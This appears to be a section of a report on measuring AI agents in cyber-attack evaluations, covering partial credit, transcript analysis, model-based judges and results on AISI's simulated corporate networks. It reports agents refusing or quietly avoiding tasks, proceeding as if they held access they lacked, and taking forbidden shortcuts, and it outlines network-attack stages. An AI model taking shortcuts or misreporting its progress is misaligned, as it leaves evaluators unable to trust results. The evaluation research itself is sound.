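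Partial credit also goes wrong when an agent reaches the goal by another route. Benkraouda and colleagues divided reverse engineering into eight stages, from identifying the file to producing the flag. Their results show the problem on picoCTF, the easier of their two task sets:

| Task set | Stages completed in solved runs | Stages completed in unsolved runs |
|---|---|---|
| picoCTF | 65% | 69% |
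| NYU CTF Bench | 71% | 47% |

On picoCTF, failed runs earned more partial credit than successful ones. Agents could often find the flag without a full analysis, and they completed the stage of examining the program's structure in only 6% of solved runs. On the harder NYU tasks, solved runs earned more partial credit, as expected. The clearest early difference was that agents recognised the program's main algorithm in 76% of solved runs and 46% of unsolved ones.

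Ranking models by partial credit can also be misleading. GPT-5.3 Codex completed the most stages on average (62.1%) but solved the fewest challenges (44.7%). Opus 4.7 solved the most challenges (62.4%) but completed only 56.3% of the stages on average.

Benkraouda and colleagues also measured the longest unbroken sequence of stages from the start, which penalises shortcuts even more heavily. On picoCTF, this sequence averaged 16% of the stages in solved runs and 33% in unsolved runs.

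One remedy is to give every solved run full credit and report the success rate next to the partial score. DeepRed also recommends a separate list of checkpoints for each solution path. That works only for paths the evaluators know about, and a write-up may describe just one of several.

### Repeated commands

Repetition is easy to count, but studies define it differently. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) counts a run as stuck if the agent repeats the same action three times in a row. An 8-billion-parameter model got stuck in 51.6% of its runs on Cybench, and in 22.9% after further training on simulated cybersecurity runs. These figures exclude runs that exceeded 40 steps or the model's memory limit, where loops may be more common. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* uses nearly the same rule and found loops in 12.4% of one anonymised model's runs.

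*DeLoop* (2026), a paper on general-purpose agents, counts a repeated command only if its result is also the same as before. This is a better measure of wasted effort than counting every repeated command, because an agent may repeat one for a good reason, such as checking whether a long search has finished, and a new result gives it new information. The rule also catches loops in which the agent does something else between repeats, which a rule about consecutive actions misses.

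Benkraouda and colleagues measured the share of shell commands in each run that repeated an earlier one on the NYU tasks. If a solved run and a failed run are picked at random, the failed run has the higher share about 68% to 74% of the time, counting ties as half. Repetition is a useful warning sign, but it may be more a result of failure than a cause. Failed runs on these tasks lasted about six times as long as solved ones (a median of 12.2 minutes against 1.9), which left much more time for commands to recur.

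### Tokens per activity on CyberGym

Lu and colleagues studied where the tokens go in 200 CyberGym runs. They tested four scaffolds on ten tasks, once without help and once with each of four cost-saving methods. Agents received the vulnerable code, the entry point and brief guidance on the input format, but no description of the flaw, and any crash counted as a success. Without the cost-saving methods, the results were:

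| Scaffold and model | Successes | Cost of all ten runs | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10 | $8.58 | $0.86 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 8 | $21.43 | $2.68 |
| EnIGMA, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 | $21.06 | $4.21 |
| Cybench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 | $49.34 | $9.87 |

The same model cost over 11 times as much per success in the Cybench scaffold as in OpenCode.

The 200 runs used 776.6 million tokens. Lu and colleagues labelled each of the 32,924 model calls by purpose to see what the tokens were used for. The command alone does not always show the purpose, because an agent may search the code either to find its way around or to test an idea about the flaw. Two of the researchers therefore labelled 20 runs by hand and wrote rules for labelling the rest, and a language model then checked the rule-based labels. One researcher also read the 67 failed runs and recorded what had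 blocked the agent. A run with several obstacles was counted as an equal fraction under each.

| Activity | Share of tokens, all runs | Share of obstacles, failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and understanding code | 43.1% | 28.4% |
| Working out the flaw and how to trigger it | 17.3% | 40.3% |
| Everything else | 39.6% | 31.3% |

Agents spent the most tokens on reading code, but their most common obstacle was working out how to trigger the flaw. Using fewer tokens to read code would therefore lower costs without removing that obstacle. Problems with the environment accounted for about half of the remaining obstacles. This breakdown mostly reflects two scaffolds, Cybench and EnIGMA, which produced 60 of the 67 failures.

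The combined token share of the two main activities is more reliable than the split between them. The language model's check of the labels showed that the rules often confused the two. Correcting the labels lowered the share for understanding code from 55.8% to 43.1% and raised the share for the other activity from 4.8% to 17.3%, but their total barely changed. The final labels later matched the researchers' judgement in 94% of 200 randomly chosen calls.

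An activity's share of tokens also depends on when it happens, because later calls resend a longer history. In the earlier example of a 50-step run, the same search would use more than eight times as many tokens at step 50 as at step 5. An activity that comes late in the run may therefore have a large share even if the agent doesn't do it often.

In 38 of the 200 runs, Lu and colleagues saw no result in the logs from the agent testing an input. All 38 failed, making up more than half of the failures. All but four of these 38 runs came from Cybench and EnIGMA, and none came from OpenCode.

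Agents divide their tokens differently on other tasks. In *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026), agents attacked a simulated company network and used the largest share of their tokens, 30% to 36%, to take over accounts and gain higher access rights. The paper's phases do not match Lu and colleagues' activities, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

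### What the cost-saving methods achieved

AgentDiet shortens the run's history, and Revelio suggests likely flaws before the main model starts. PAgent shows the agent which parts of the program its input reached, and CodeGraph provides a searchable map of the code.

Lu and colleagues paired each of the 160 runs that used a method with the plain run of the same scaffold on the same task. Both runs succeeded in 91 pairs, and the method lowered the cost in 39 of these (24.4% of all 160 pairs). Only the run with the method succeeded in 14 pairs, and only the plain run succeeded in 21.

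The methods were cheaper in 43% of the 91 pairs, compared with the half or so expected by chance if they had no effect on cost. Some groups had large savings. For example, PAgent cut the total cost of the Cybench runs from $49.34 to $15.25, with six successes instead of five. But all four methods raised OpenCode's total cost, by 18% to 31%.

Apparent savings can be misleading. AgentDiet lowered the total cost of Codex's ten runs by 26%, but raised the cost by 10% on the seven tasks that Codex solved both with and without AgentDiet, so the overall saving came from the other three. Revelio cut the cost of Codex's main model by 39%, but preparatory work by extra models raised the total to 15% above the cost without Revelio.

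Lu and colleagues then built AVRI, a tool that records how input moves through the program and what conditions would trigger a flaw. The agent can return to these notes instead of rereading the code. On 20 new tasks, AVRI reduced the cost by 18.0% for Codex and 23.7% for OpenCode, with no change in their success rates.

The result is promising but needs to be repeated independently, because the comparison uses one selected run per task and the researchers were testing their own tool. Costs also vary widely between tasks. Codex's plain runs averaged $2.14 on the first ten tasks and $6.63 on the 20 new ones, so a few expensive runs could greatly affect the total.

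### A stop reason is not a cause

The same stop reason can have unrelated causes. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) found that its agent failed most often by exceeding the maximum number of attempts. The researchers read those runs and saw two likely explanations. In some runs, the command tool delivered output in small pieces, each of which used up an attempt. In others, the agent's first idea failed and it began writing about irrelevant matters, such as the importance of capture-the-flag competitions. A better command tool might fix the first problem but not the second.

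Benkraouda and colleagues tested whether failed runs would succeed once the reason they had stopped was removed. With the spending cap raised from $3 to $5, Opus 4.7 solved 14% of the 28 failures retested and GPT-5 solved 10% of 29. GPT-5 solved one of nine when allowed 50 planning rounds instead of 30. GPT-5.3 Codex solved 15% of 47 failures when instructed to keep trying, and 10% of 41 when the instructions also ruled out giving up. Many of the remaining runs stopped for a different reason, with Codex running out of rounds instead of giving up and GPT-5 reaching the spending cap instead of the round limit.

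The researchers conclude that the agents mostly lacked skill, not resources. Their results show that a run can end at its cap without the cap being the main problem, but don't rule out that a much larger budget would help. They raised the budget only from $3 to $5, whereas AISI found its late solves by raising the budget fivefold. The sample is also small, so 4 successes in 28 runs are compatible with a true rate of 4% to 33%. And because they did not repeat the failed runs under the old limits, some of the new successes may have come from a second try alone.

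Giving up can be sensible. When GPT-5.3 Codex had to continue, most of its failed attempts still failed and cost more. Stopping early probably helps explain why it had the lowest cost per solved challenge of the nine models, at $0.86 compared with $2.11 for the next cheapest.

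## Transcripts: why agents fail

A run log can show that an agent repeated a failing command until it reached its limit, but not why it did so. The best evidence of the reason is the transcript, which also contains what the model wrote between commands. Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts* notes that a single transcript can have hundreds of thousands of tokens. Evaluators therefore read only a sample themselves, and sometimes have a language model read the rest.

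### Coding a sample of failures

To code transcripts, researchers assign each failed run to a category, such as "used a tool incorrectly" or "forgot an earlier finding". They start by choosing which runs to read. A random sample is best for estimating how common each cause is. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at AISI, METR, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and other organisations, also suggests looking at unusual runs. These include runs that ended near a limit, successes after suspiciously few steps, and failures on easy tasks by models that solved harder ones. Such runs are good for finding problems but make them look more common than they are.

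Next, the researchers write a coding scheme. They read some transcripts without fixed categories, note what went wrong and group their notes. Each category needs a definition, with examples of what counts and what doesn't. Dubois and colleagues recommend an "other" category, so that new kinds of failure don't get put in the closest existing category.

Two people then label the same runs independently, ideally without knowing what result the researchers expect. The share of runs on which they agree can be misleading if one label is much more common than the rest. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

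κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. Suppose each coder labels 20 of 200 transcripts as refusals, but they have only 10 of these in common. They agree on 180 transcripts, or 90%. Two people who each picked 20 transcripts at random would already agree on 82%, so kappa is only 0.44. The coders would then discuss their disagreements, sharpen the definitions and code new transcripts.

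Even when annotators agree perfectly on a label, it is only a hypothesis about why the agent failed. To test it, researchers change the suspected cause, leave everything else alone and rerun the task. They also need to rerun some failed tasks without the change, because agents would succeed at some of them on a second try anyway.

### 200 failed penetration tests

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran five open-source agents, each with four models, on three benchmarks. XBOW has 104 web security tasks, the PentestGPT benchmark has 13 vulnerable machines, and GOAD is a simulated company network of five machines.

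Two researchers coded 40 failed runs from each agent, 200 in all. They worked independently, settled their disagreements by discussion and published no agreement statistic. They divided the failures into two groups:

| Failure | Share of the 200 runs |
|---|---|
| **Capability gaps** | **42%** |
| Missing tool or incorrect syntax | 26% |
| Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% |
| **Complexity barriers** | **58%** |
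| Forgetting earlier findings | 18% |
| Committing too early to one line of attack | 16% |
| Poor balance between exploring and attacking | 12% |
| Failing to connect completed stages | 12% |

A run has a capability gap if the agent describes the right approach but can't carry it out. It has a complexity barrier if the agent used its tools successfully earlier in the run but then loses track of what it knows or puts its effort in the wrong place.

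Complexity barriers were more common on longer tasks. XBOW tasks typically take one to three steps, and 68% of failures on them were capability gaps. Attacks on GOAD take five to ten steps, and 79% of failures were complexity barriers. Deng and colleagues conclude that complexity barriers are the main type of failure once a task needs more than five steps. The number of steps may not be the only reason, because GOAD also differs from XBOW in its operating systems, its tools and the kind of attack it requires. The overall split of 42% to 58% also depends on how many of the 200 runs came from each benchmark, which the paper doesn't specify.

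### Testing the two categories

Deng and colleagues tested the first category by giving one agent, PentestGPT, the tool documentation and instructions it had lacked. Its success rate on XBOW rose from 27% to 38%, which means the additions fixed about 15% of its failures. If better tooling could fix 68% of them, as the coding suggests, the success rate should have risen to about 77%. Some of the remaining failures may have needed different tools, or the coders may have miscategorized them.

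The researchers attribute complexity barriers to agents' inability to judge how difficult a line of attack is while they are pursuing it. Their agent, PentestGPT v2, estimates difficulty from the number of steps remaining, the strength of the evidence, the share of the model's memory already in use and the success of earlier attempts. It abandons a line of attack that still looks too difficult after three attempts.

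The paper reports that adding difficulty estimates to agents lowered the rate of complexity barriers from 58% to 27% and left the rate of capability gaps unchanged. If these rates are shares of the original failures, the change turned about 31% of failed runs into successes. They can't be shares of the remaining failures, because those would have to add up to 100%. The paper doesn't describe the runs behind these figures, so it is hard to judge how reliable they are.

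A better-documented experiment added the parts of PentestGPT v2 one at a time, using GPT-5.2:

| Agent | XBOW tasks solved | Vulnerable machines taken over, of 13 | GOAD machines taken over, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With better tools | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With difficulty estimates and a new search method | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With a separate memory | 85% | 12 | 4 |

On GOAD, better tools made no difference, while better planning and memory doubled the number of machines taken over. This supports the diagnosis for long attacks, although the gain is only two machines on one network. The XBOW results fit less well, because planning and memory together added 17 points and tools added 14, even though the coders had attributed most XBOW failures to capability gaps. The order in which the parts were added could partly explain this, since a later part is credited with any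 success that also depends on earlier ones.

### Planner, executor and validator

The National Research Council of Canada has published two studies of an agent that checks its own progress. A planner chooses the next step and writes the commands, an executor runs them on a simulated company network, and a validator decides from the output whether the step succeeded. The planner and validator use the same model. *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, May 2026) tested five models on two attacks. An expert had divided one attack into nine steps and the other into ten. The agents either followed the expert's plan, wrote their own or worked fully autonomously.

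With the expert's plan, three of the five models completed all nine steps of the easier attack, but none completed more than six of the ten steps in the harder one. These are the best of several runs. The completion rates for the other two conditions aren't comparable, because agents that wrote their own plans also chose the number of steps.

The validator can derail a run by rejecting a step that succeeded, which makes the agent waste tokens repeating it, or by accepting a step that failed, which leaves the agent relying on access it doesn't have. Mamun and colleagues checked every verdict in the expert-planned runs by hand and report that the verdicts matched the success criteria. But elsewhere they describe the validator as prone to both kinds of error, and they give no error rates.

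A correct verdict from the validator doesn't help if the planner ignores it. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used 133,000 tokens over 29 minutes searching for login details. The validator correctly recorded a failure, but the agent carried on as if it had gained access, reused an old password on a new machine and got no further. In another run, Sonnet spent about 260,000 tokens, a fifth of the total, on 15 failed attempts at a single step.

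An agent can also reach the goal after failing a step that its plan treats as essential. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a 20-step plan for the easier attack and completed every step except obtaining an administrator's login details, but it found another way to read the protected file. Mamun and colleagues list this run as 19 out of 20 in one table and as a 100% success in another, with a note that it is atypical. A failed step therefore isn't necessarily why a run failed.

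### A score for unusual effort

Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Cyber Agents Struggle*, the September study, measure how much more effort a model needs for a step than other models do. For tokens, attempts and time, they calculate

z = (x − μ) / σ

where x is the model's value for the step, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation across models. The score is the sum of the three z values, with negative values counted as zero. It covers only runs with the expert's plan, because the models need to attempt the same steps.

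The score can show where a model struggled even if it succeeded, but not how severely. Suppose three models each use 20,000 tokens on a step and a fourth uses 60,000. The fourth model's z value is 1.73. If it had used 600,000 tokens, the z value would still be 1.73, because the outlier also increases the standard deviation. If every model wastes the same effort on a step, the score for that step is zero. Steps that no model reaches get no score, as happened with the last three steps of the harder attack.

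Lohrasbi and colleagues also used five language models as judges to read each transcript and name the main bottleneck. The judges had to distinguish the visible symptom from its immediate cause and from the root cause that made the problem persist. For 12 of the 23 runs in the main comparison, at least four judges chose the same category. If each judge had picked at random from three categories, this would have happened in about three runs. The judges' choices evidently depended on something in the transcripts, but the judges may make the same mistakes, and no human labelled the runs for comparison.

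The diagnoses also depended on who wrote the plan. On the easier attack, the judges mostly blamed poorly executed commands when the agent followed the expert's plan, and poor planning when it wrote its own. On the harder attack, roughly the reverse was true. At least four judges named planning as the main bottleneck in the Opus run that reached its goal by another route, so a run in this study could have a bottleneck and still succeed.

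Across the 29 runs with complete results, 124 of 145 judgements named the validator or another part of the surrounding system as a contributing problem. In some cases, the validator accepted the creation of a file or the start of a program as proof that the step had worked. These runs may understate what the models could do with a better validator. The researchers selected the best run in each condition, so the figures don't show how common these problems are in general.

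### What AISI found in 6,390 transcripts

The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a 2025 case study that tested nine models, released between February 2024 and May 2025, on 71 capture-the-flag tasks. The institute ran each model ten times on each task and did not name the models.

The most serious problem showed up in the length of the transcripts. In about 30% of one model's runs, almost every message was a refusal. The model usually submitted its apology through the flag-submission tool, which it used 60,000 times in 710 runs. Its success rate therefore included many tasks it had never attempted. AISI concluded that the model might have scored much higher if it had tried them.

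Other models stopped working without openly refusing. They said the task was impossible, asked for more information or told the user what to do next. Their messages grew longer as they made fewer tool calls. The scaffold kept prompting them to continue, which used up tokens and filled the history with mostly unhelpful text.

AISI measured these habits by having GPT-4.1 check individual messages for statements such as "the task can't be solved with the information provided". This was more reliable than giving GPT-4.1 a whole transcript. Checking 90 failed runs for one statement cost about £30, so checking all 6,390 transcripts would cost roughly £2,100.

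The message checks found almost none of these habits in the newest model from either developer. But a keyword search found a standard refusal in 10% of one model's transcripts and a usage-policy warning in 31%. Both results can be true because the message checks covered only a small selection of tasks and counted messages, while the keyword search counted transcripts. An evaluator who used only the message checks would still have missed the problem. AISI validated those checks only by spot-checking some results.

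### From keyword search to model-based judge

Dubois and colleagues set out a seven-step procedure for this kind of analysis using Inspect Scout, open-source software for searching transcripts. Evaluators decide what they want to know, organise the transcripts, read some of them, narrow the question, build a scanner, validate it and use the results. A scanner is any automatic check, from a keyword search to a language model acting as judge.

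In their example, models scored unexpectedly low on capture-the-flag tasks. Some of the transcripts suggested that the models were refusing. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found only some of the refusals, because the wording varied between models. The researchers then wrote a model-based scanner that sorts runs into four groups: no refusal, a partial refusal followed by real progress, avoidance without an open refusal, and persistent refusal.

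In early tests, the scanner sometimes tried to continue the cybersecurity task instead of judging the transcript, so the researchers clarified its role in the instructions. They also recommend asking a judge to explain its reasoning before giving a label and to cite the passages that support the label. The citations let a person check the label without reading the whole run.

Scanners can also look for faults in the task. One example in AISI's documentation checks whether a misconfigured environment kept the agent from finishing. CAISI has used model-based reviewers to look for forbidden shortcuts, because it had too many transcripts to read by hand.

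In October 2026, AISI released Transect, an open-source tool for following an agent's work through a long run. It helps evaluators find the parts worth examining closely and check their interpretation against the transcript. This helps with automatic labels, which can be hard to question when the evidence is scattered over hundreds of messages.

### Checking the judge against human readers

Evaluators validate a model-based judge by comparing its labels with human labels on a selection of transcripts. One careful reader may be enough for an objective question, such as whether a command ran, but a question that calls for interpretation, such as why an agent changed its plan, needs several. Evaluators can't expect the judge to agree with these readers more closely than the readers agree with each other.

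The selection must include transcripts that the judge did not flag, because checking only the flagged ones shows how many flags are wrong but not how many problems the judge missed. Dubois and colleagues also recommend including uncertain cases and examples of every category.

Even an accurate judge can produce many false alarms if the problem is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs failed because of a broken tool, and the judge labels 95% of both the affected and the unaffected runs correctly. It will flag about 47 of the 50 affected runs and about 48 of the 950 others. About half of the flagged runs are false alarms, so counting them all would make broken tools look almost twice as common as they are.

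Evaluators can correct the total if they know the judge's error rates:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of affected runs that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of unaffected runs that it doesn't flag. In the example, (0.095 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.95 − 1) gives the true share of affected runs, 5%. This corrects the total but doesn't show which flagged runs are false alarms.

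Judges can also favour longer texts, or text written by their own model or similar ones. This is a concern for Lohrasbi and colleagues' assessment of the validator, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored validators that used Sonnet and other models. On a scale from 0 to 1, it rated their explanations 0.92 for caution on failed steps and 0.70 on successful ones, which suggests that validators tend to be overconfident about successes. There were no human labels to check these scores against, so the gap could also come from the judge.

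A validated judge may become unreliable when evaluators replace its underlying model, so Dubois and colleagues recommend revalidating the whole setup. Revalidation also makes sense when testing a new agent, because it may refuse or fail in ways that were absent from the original selection.

### Why a plausible diagnosis may be wrong

The categories often overlap. If an agent forgets a password and then fails to log in, one coder might record a memory failure and another a faulty command. Deng and colleagues describe capability gaps as problems that engineering can fix and complexity barriers as problems that persist regardless of tools. Yet their separate memory, which is also engineering, reduced complexity barrier failures. Coders can record several causes per run, as Lu and colleagues did for CyberGym, but each cause's share then depends on how they weight the causes.

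The first visible error may have no effect on the outcome. In one of Mamun and colleagues' runs, the agent failed three times to prepare the target machine and succeeded on the fourth attempt. In the Sonnet run with the old password, the failed login was easy to see, but the decisive mistake came earlier, when the agent continued without the access it needed. Researchers can test whether a suspected mistake was decisive by restarting the run just before it, correcting it and seeing whether the agent then succeeds. AISI's list of future work includes questions about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently at a given message.

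An agent's stated reasons are weak evidence too. Deng and colleagues identify capability gaps partly by whether the agent describes the right approach, but an agent may describe one plan and follow another. One model in AISI's study gave up, explaining at length that it lacked access to essential files. A reader can check whether the files were there, but not whether that is why the model stopped. Some models also write very little. For the newest model from one developer, more than three-quarters of the text fields that accompany tool calls were empty, so anyone coding those steps has only the commands and their results.

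Findings about older models can become outdated quickly. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 raised PentestGPT's success rate on XBOW from 27% to 42%, a larger gain than adding the missing documentation had produced. To study forgetting, Deng and colleagues filled part of a model's available memory with earlier output. The model followed over 90% of instructions correctly when its memory was 40% full, 78% at 60% full and 61% at 80% full. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so newer models may start forgetting at a different point.

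### What to change before the next run

Each diagnosis suggests a different change to the evaluation:

| Likely cause | Typical evidence | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Budget too small | The agent is still making progress at the cap | Raise the cap |
| Faulty tool or scaffold | The agent has a workable plan, but commands hang or output is lost | Fix the fault and rerun all models |
| Broken task | A necessary file or service is missing | Repair the task and discard the old results |
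| Refusal | The agent declines or avoids the task | Arrange authorised access, or report refusals separately |
| Wrong verdict by the validator | The output doesn't support the verdict | Check the state of the target machine directly |
| Lost information or poor planning | The agent repeats finished work or stays on a dead end | Test a scaffold with a separate memory or better search |
| Missing skill | The agent never finds the key idea, although everything else works | Keep the task and retest with newer models |

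Two failures of PentestGPT v2 show why similar scores can call for different responses. On GOAD, the agent identified the attack it needed for the fifth machine but ran out of tokens before completing it, so the next test should be a larger budget. On the one machine in the PentestGPT benchmark that it never took over, the agent faced a custom protocol with no public documentation, and its own rule made it give up after three attempts. More tokens alone would not have helped. Evaluators would first have to relax that rule, and a missing skill would be the likely explanation only if the agent still failed with plenty of tokens.

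## Simulated network attacks: long runs in small numbers

GOAD, the network on which PentestGPT v2 ran out of tokens, has five machines. AISI's simulated corporate network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines on four subnets (sections of a network with limited access between them). According to The Decoder, the agent starts without login details and has to find weaknesses, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database. AISI divides this attack into 32 steps.

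### What a range adds to single puzzles

In April 2026, the early version of Claude Mythos Preview solved AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks in 73% of attempts, but finished The Last Ones in only 3 of 10 runs. AISI explains that even expert-level tasks test skills in isolation, while a real attack requires dozens of steps across several machines. The agent has to remember a password it found hours earlier, notice when a step has failed and decide which machine to attack next.

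Small error rates also compound over a long chain of steps. An agent that gets past each step independently with probability q finishes a 32-step attack with probability q³². That is 3% if q is 90%, 19% if q is 95% and 72% if q is 99%. An agent that finishes 30% of its runs would have a q of 96.3%, and it would need 98.4% to finish 60%.

These figures show why completion rates on a range can jump from one model to the next. In this example, the completion rate doubles when the failure rate per step falls from 3.7% to 1.6%, a change that would be hard to see on single puzzles. The figures don't measure any model's reliability, because real steps differ in difficulty and an agent can often retry one that failed.

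### Few networks and few runs

The runs themselves are affordable. At AISI's price of $85 for an Opus run on The Last Ones, ten runs cost $850. But they are slow, and each needs a fresh copy of the network because the agent changes the machines it attacks.

Building the networks is the larger obstacle. AISI's Zero Energy range took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Straits Times (*OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*). In May 2026, AISI had only two ranges, too few to estimate time horizons.

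AISI's April comparison on The Last Ones combined different numbers of runs:

| Model | Runs averaged up to 10 million tokens | Runs averaged up to 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 5 |
| Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex, Sonnet 4.5 | 15 | 5 |
| Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4o | 10 | None |

For four of the models, the average therefore covers fewer runs above 10 million tokens than below. Suppose 15 runs average 8 completed steps at that point, and the 5 of them that continue average 10. The curve would jump by two steps at 10 million tokens even though no agent had made progress. AISI marks the point on its chart with a dashed line, so readers can allow for the change in the number of runs.

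The chart also shades the band between each model's best and worst runs, which tends to widen as the number of runs grows. If results are roughly normally distributed, ten runs produce a band about 30% wider than five runs by an equally consistent model. A narrow band may therefore mean only that AISI ran the model fewer times.

AISI reported in July that no model had finished The Last Ones on fewer than 30 million tokens, so there was no reason to expect Sonnet 3.7 or GPT-4o to finish within 10 million. Their runs are useful only for comparing how many steps the models completed.

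### Results on The Last Ones

AISI's published results for the two leading models of spring 2026 changed within weeks:

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | No completion reported |
| GPT-5.5, May report | 3 of 10 | No completion reported |

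For Mythos Preview, the reason AISI gives is that Anthropic had provided a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved later in its development. AISI points out that a model's capabilities can change noticeably without a new release. A report on a range should therefore name the checkpoint as well as the model.

The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 runs, while AISI's May post gives 3 in 10 without commenting on the change. AISI attributes its figures to its "latest testing", which suggests a new set of runs, though it may have rescored an old one. If the runs were new, chance alone could explain the difference. An agent with a true success rate of 25% would get exactly two successes in ten runs 28% of the time and exactly three 25% of the time. Combining two separate sets would also narrow the 95% interval, from 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10 runs to 9% to 49% for 5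 in 20.

The rise from 3 to 6 successes for Mythos Preview could also be due to chance. The first complete run is firmer evidence, because a single success shows that a model can carry out the whole attack, even if its success rate is uncertain. For a government deciding whether to warn companies about a new kind of attack, that ability may matter more than whether the rate is 30% or 60%.

The average number of steps completed also reflects progress in failed runs. The early Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and Opus 4.6, an older model, came next with 16. But three of Mythos Preview's ten runs completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, only a little more than Opus 4.6. The three complete runs account for roughly four-fifths of Mythos Preview's lead.

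An average can also hide where agents get stuck. An average of 16 steps could mean that every run stopped at step 16, or that half stopped at step 8 and half at step 24. If every run stops at the same step, evaluators should examine that step, because it may require a skill the model lacks or contain a fault. If the stopping points vary, the agent is more likely to have a general problem with long tasks.

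In July, AISI reported that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, but then stalled. AISI cautions that progress curves don't show whether a model stalls because it lacks the cybersecurity skill for a particular step or because it can't sustain a long plan. Transcripts could help distinguish these causes, as could a test that starts the agent at step 11 with everything it should have found by then. An agent that still fails probably lacks the skill, and one that succeeds probably had trouble with the long run before it.

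It is also unclear how much a larger budget would help the best models. In April, AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at the cap of 100 million tokens and expected further gains beyond it. But in June, McFadyen and colleagues concluded that its performance had levelled off within the same cap. AISI had tested the stronger checkpoint between these two findings, which may explain why they differ.

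### Cooling Tower and the part nobody tested

Cooling Tower is a range focused on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and valves. The early Mythos Preview failed to complete it, getting stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. AISI therefore warned against concluding from this failure that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

An agent finishes the range with probability a · b, where a is the probability that it gets through the IT part and b is the probability that it then completes the industrial part. If a is zero, the score is zero whatever b is, so even a thousand runs would not measure the agent's industrial skills.

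The later checkpoint succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, which shows that it can do both parts but leaves b uncertain. If only those three runs got through the IT part, the agent succeeded every time it reached the industrial systems, but if all ten did, it succeeded 30% of the time. To narrow this down, AISI would need to publish how many runs reached the industrial part.

The later checkpoint may have improved only at the IT part, so the results also don't show that it is better than the early one at attacking industrial systems. If the early checkpoint also had ten attempts, a gap of 0 to 3 successes is weak evidence of any improvement on this range. If the two were equally good and three of the 20 runs succeeded, all three would come from the later one about 11% of the time.

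Evaluators can avoid this problem by testing the parts separately. In some runs, they could give the agent access to the industrial part from the start. In others, they could run the whole range to see whether the agent can combine the parts. A score of zero on the whole range would then be much easier to interpret.

### Zero Energy

AISI warned in April that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the best models. It then built harder ranges in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest of them.

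Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes the design of Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built the range with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture. The network has separate domains for general business, administrators and researchers. Its defences include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automatic protection on individual machines.

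The agent starts on its own machine with access to the network but no login details. It has to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain and prove it by recovering a stored form of the main administrator's password. AISI told the models only this goal.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network designed to resist likely attacks and checked in a security review. The network differs from The Last Ones mainly in that AISI planted no route to the goal. This makes it a better test of whether an agent can discover a route, because an agent in a range with a planted chain of weaknesses can rely on there being something to find.

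Leaving out a planted route also means that evaluators don't know in advance whether the task is possible. If every model had failed, AISI couldn't have told whether the models were too weak or the network had no usable weakness. Some runs did succeed, which proved that the goal was reachable. Evaluators also have no ready-made list of steps for giving failed runs partial credit.

### Twelve runs out of twelve

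| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. Leaving that run out is reasonable if the agent didn't cause the problem. Counting it as a failure would lower the success rate to 92%, which would hardly change the conclusion.

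A few runs are enough to show a difference this large. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol had made only three attempts. If it were as good as GPT-6.2 Astra, there would be a 1 in 455 chance that all three failures in their 15 combined runs were Sol's. More attempts would make the evidence stronger. Success rates can't show which of the two Astra models is better, since both solved the range every time.

The two models differ more clearly in cost. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 2.8 times as long as the newer model's and cost 2.6 times as much. Both models cost between $10 and $11 per hour at the median, so the newer one was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner.

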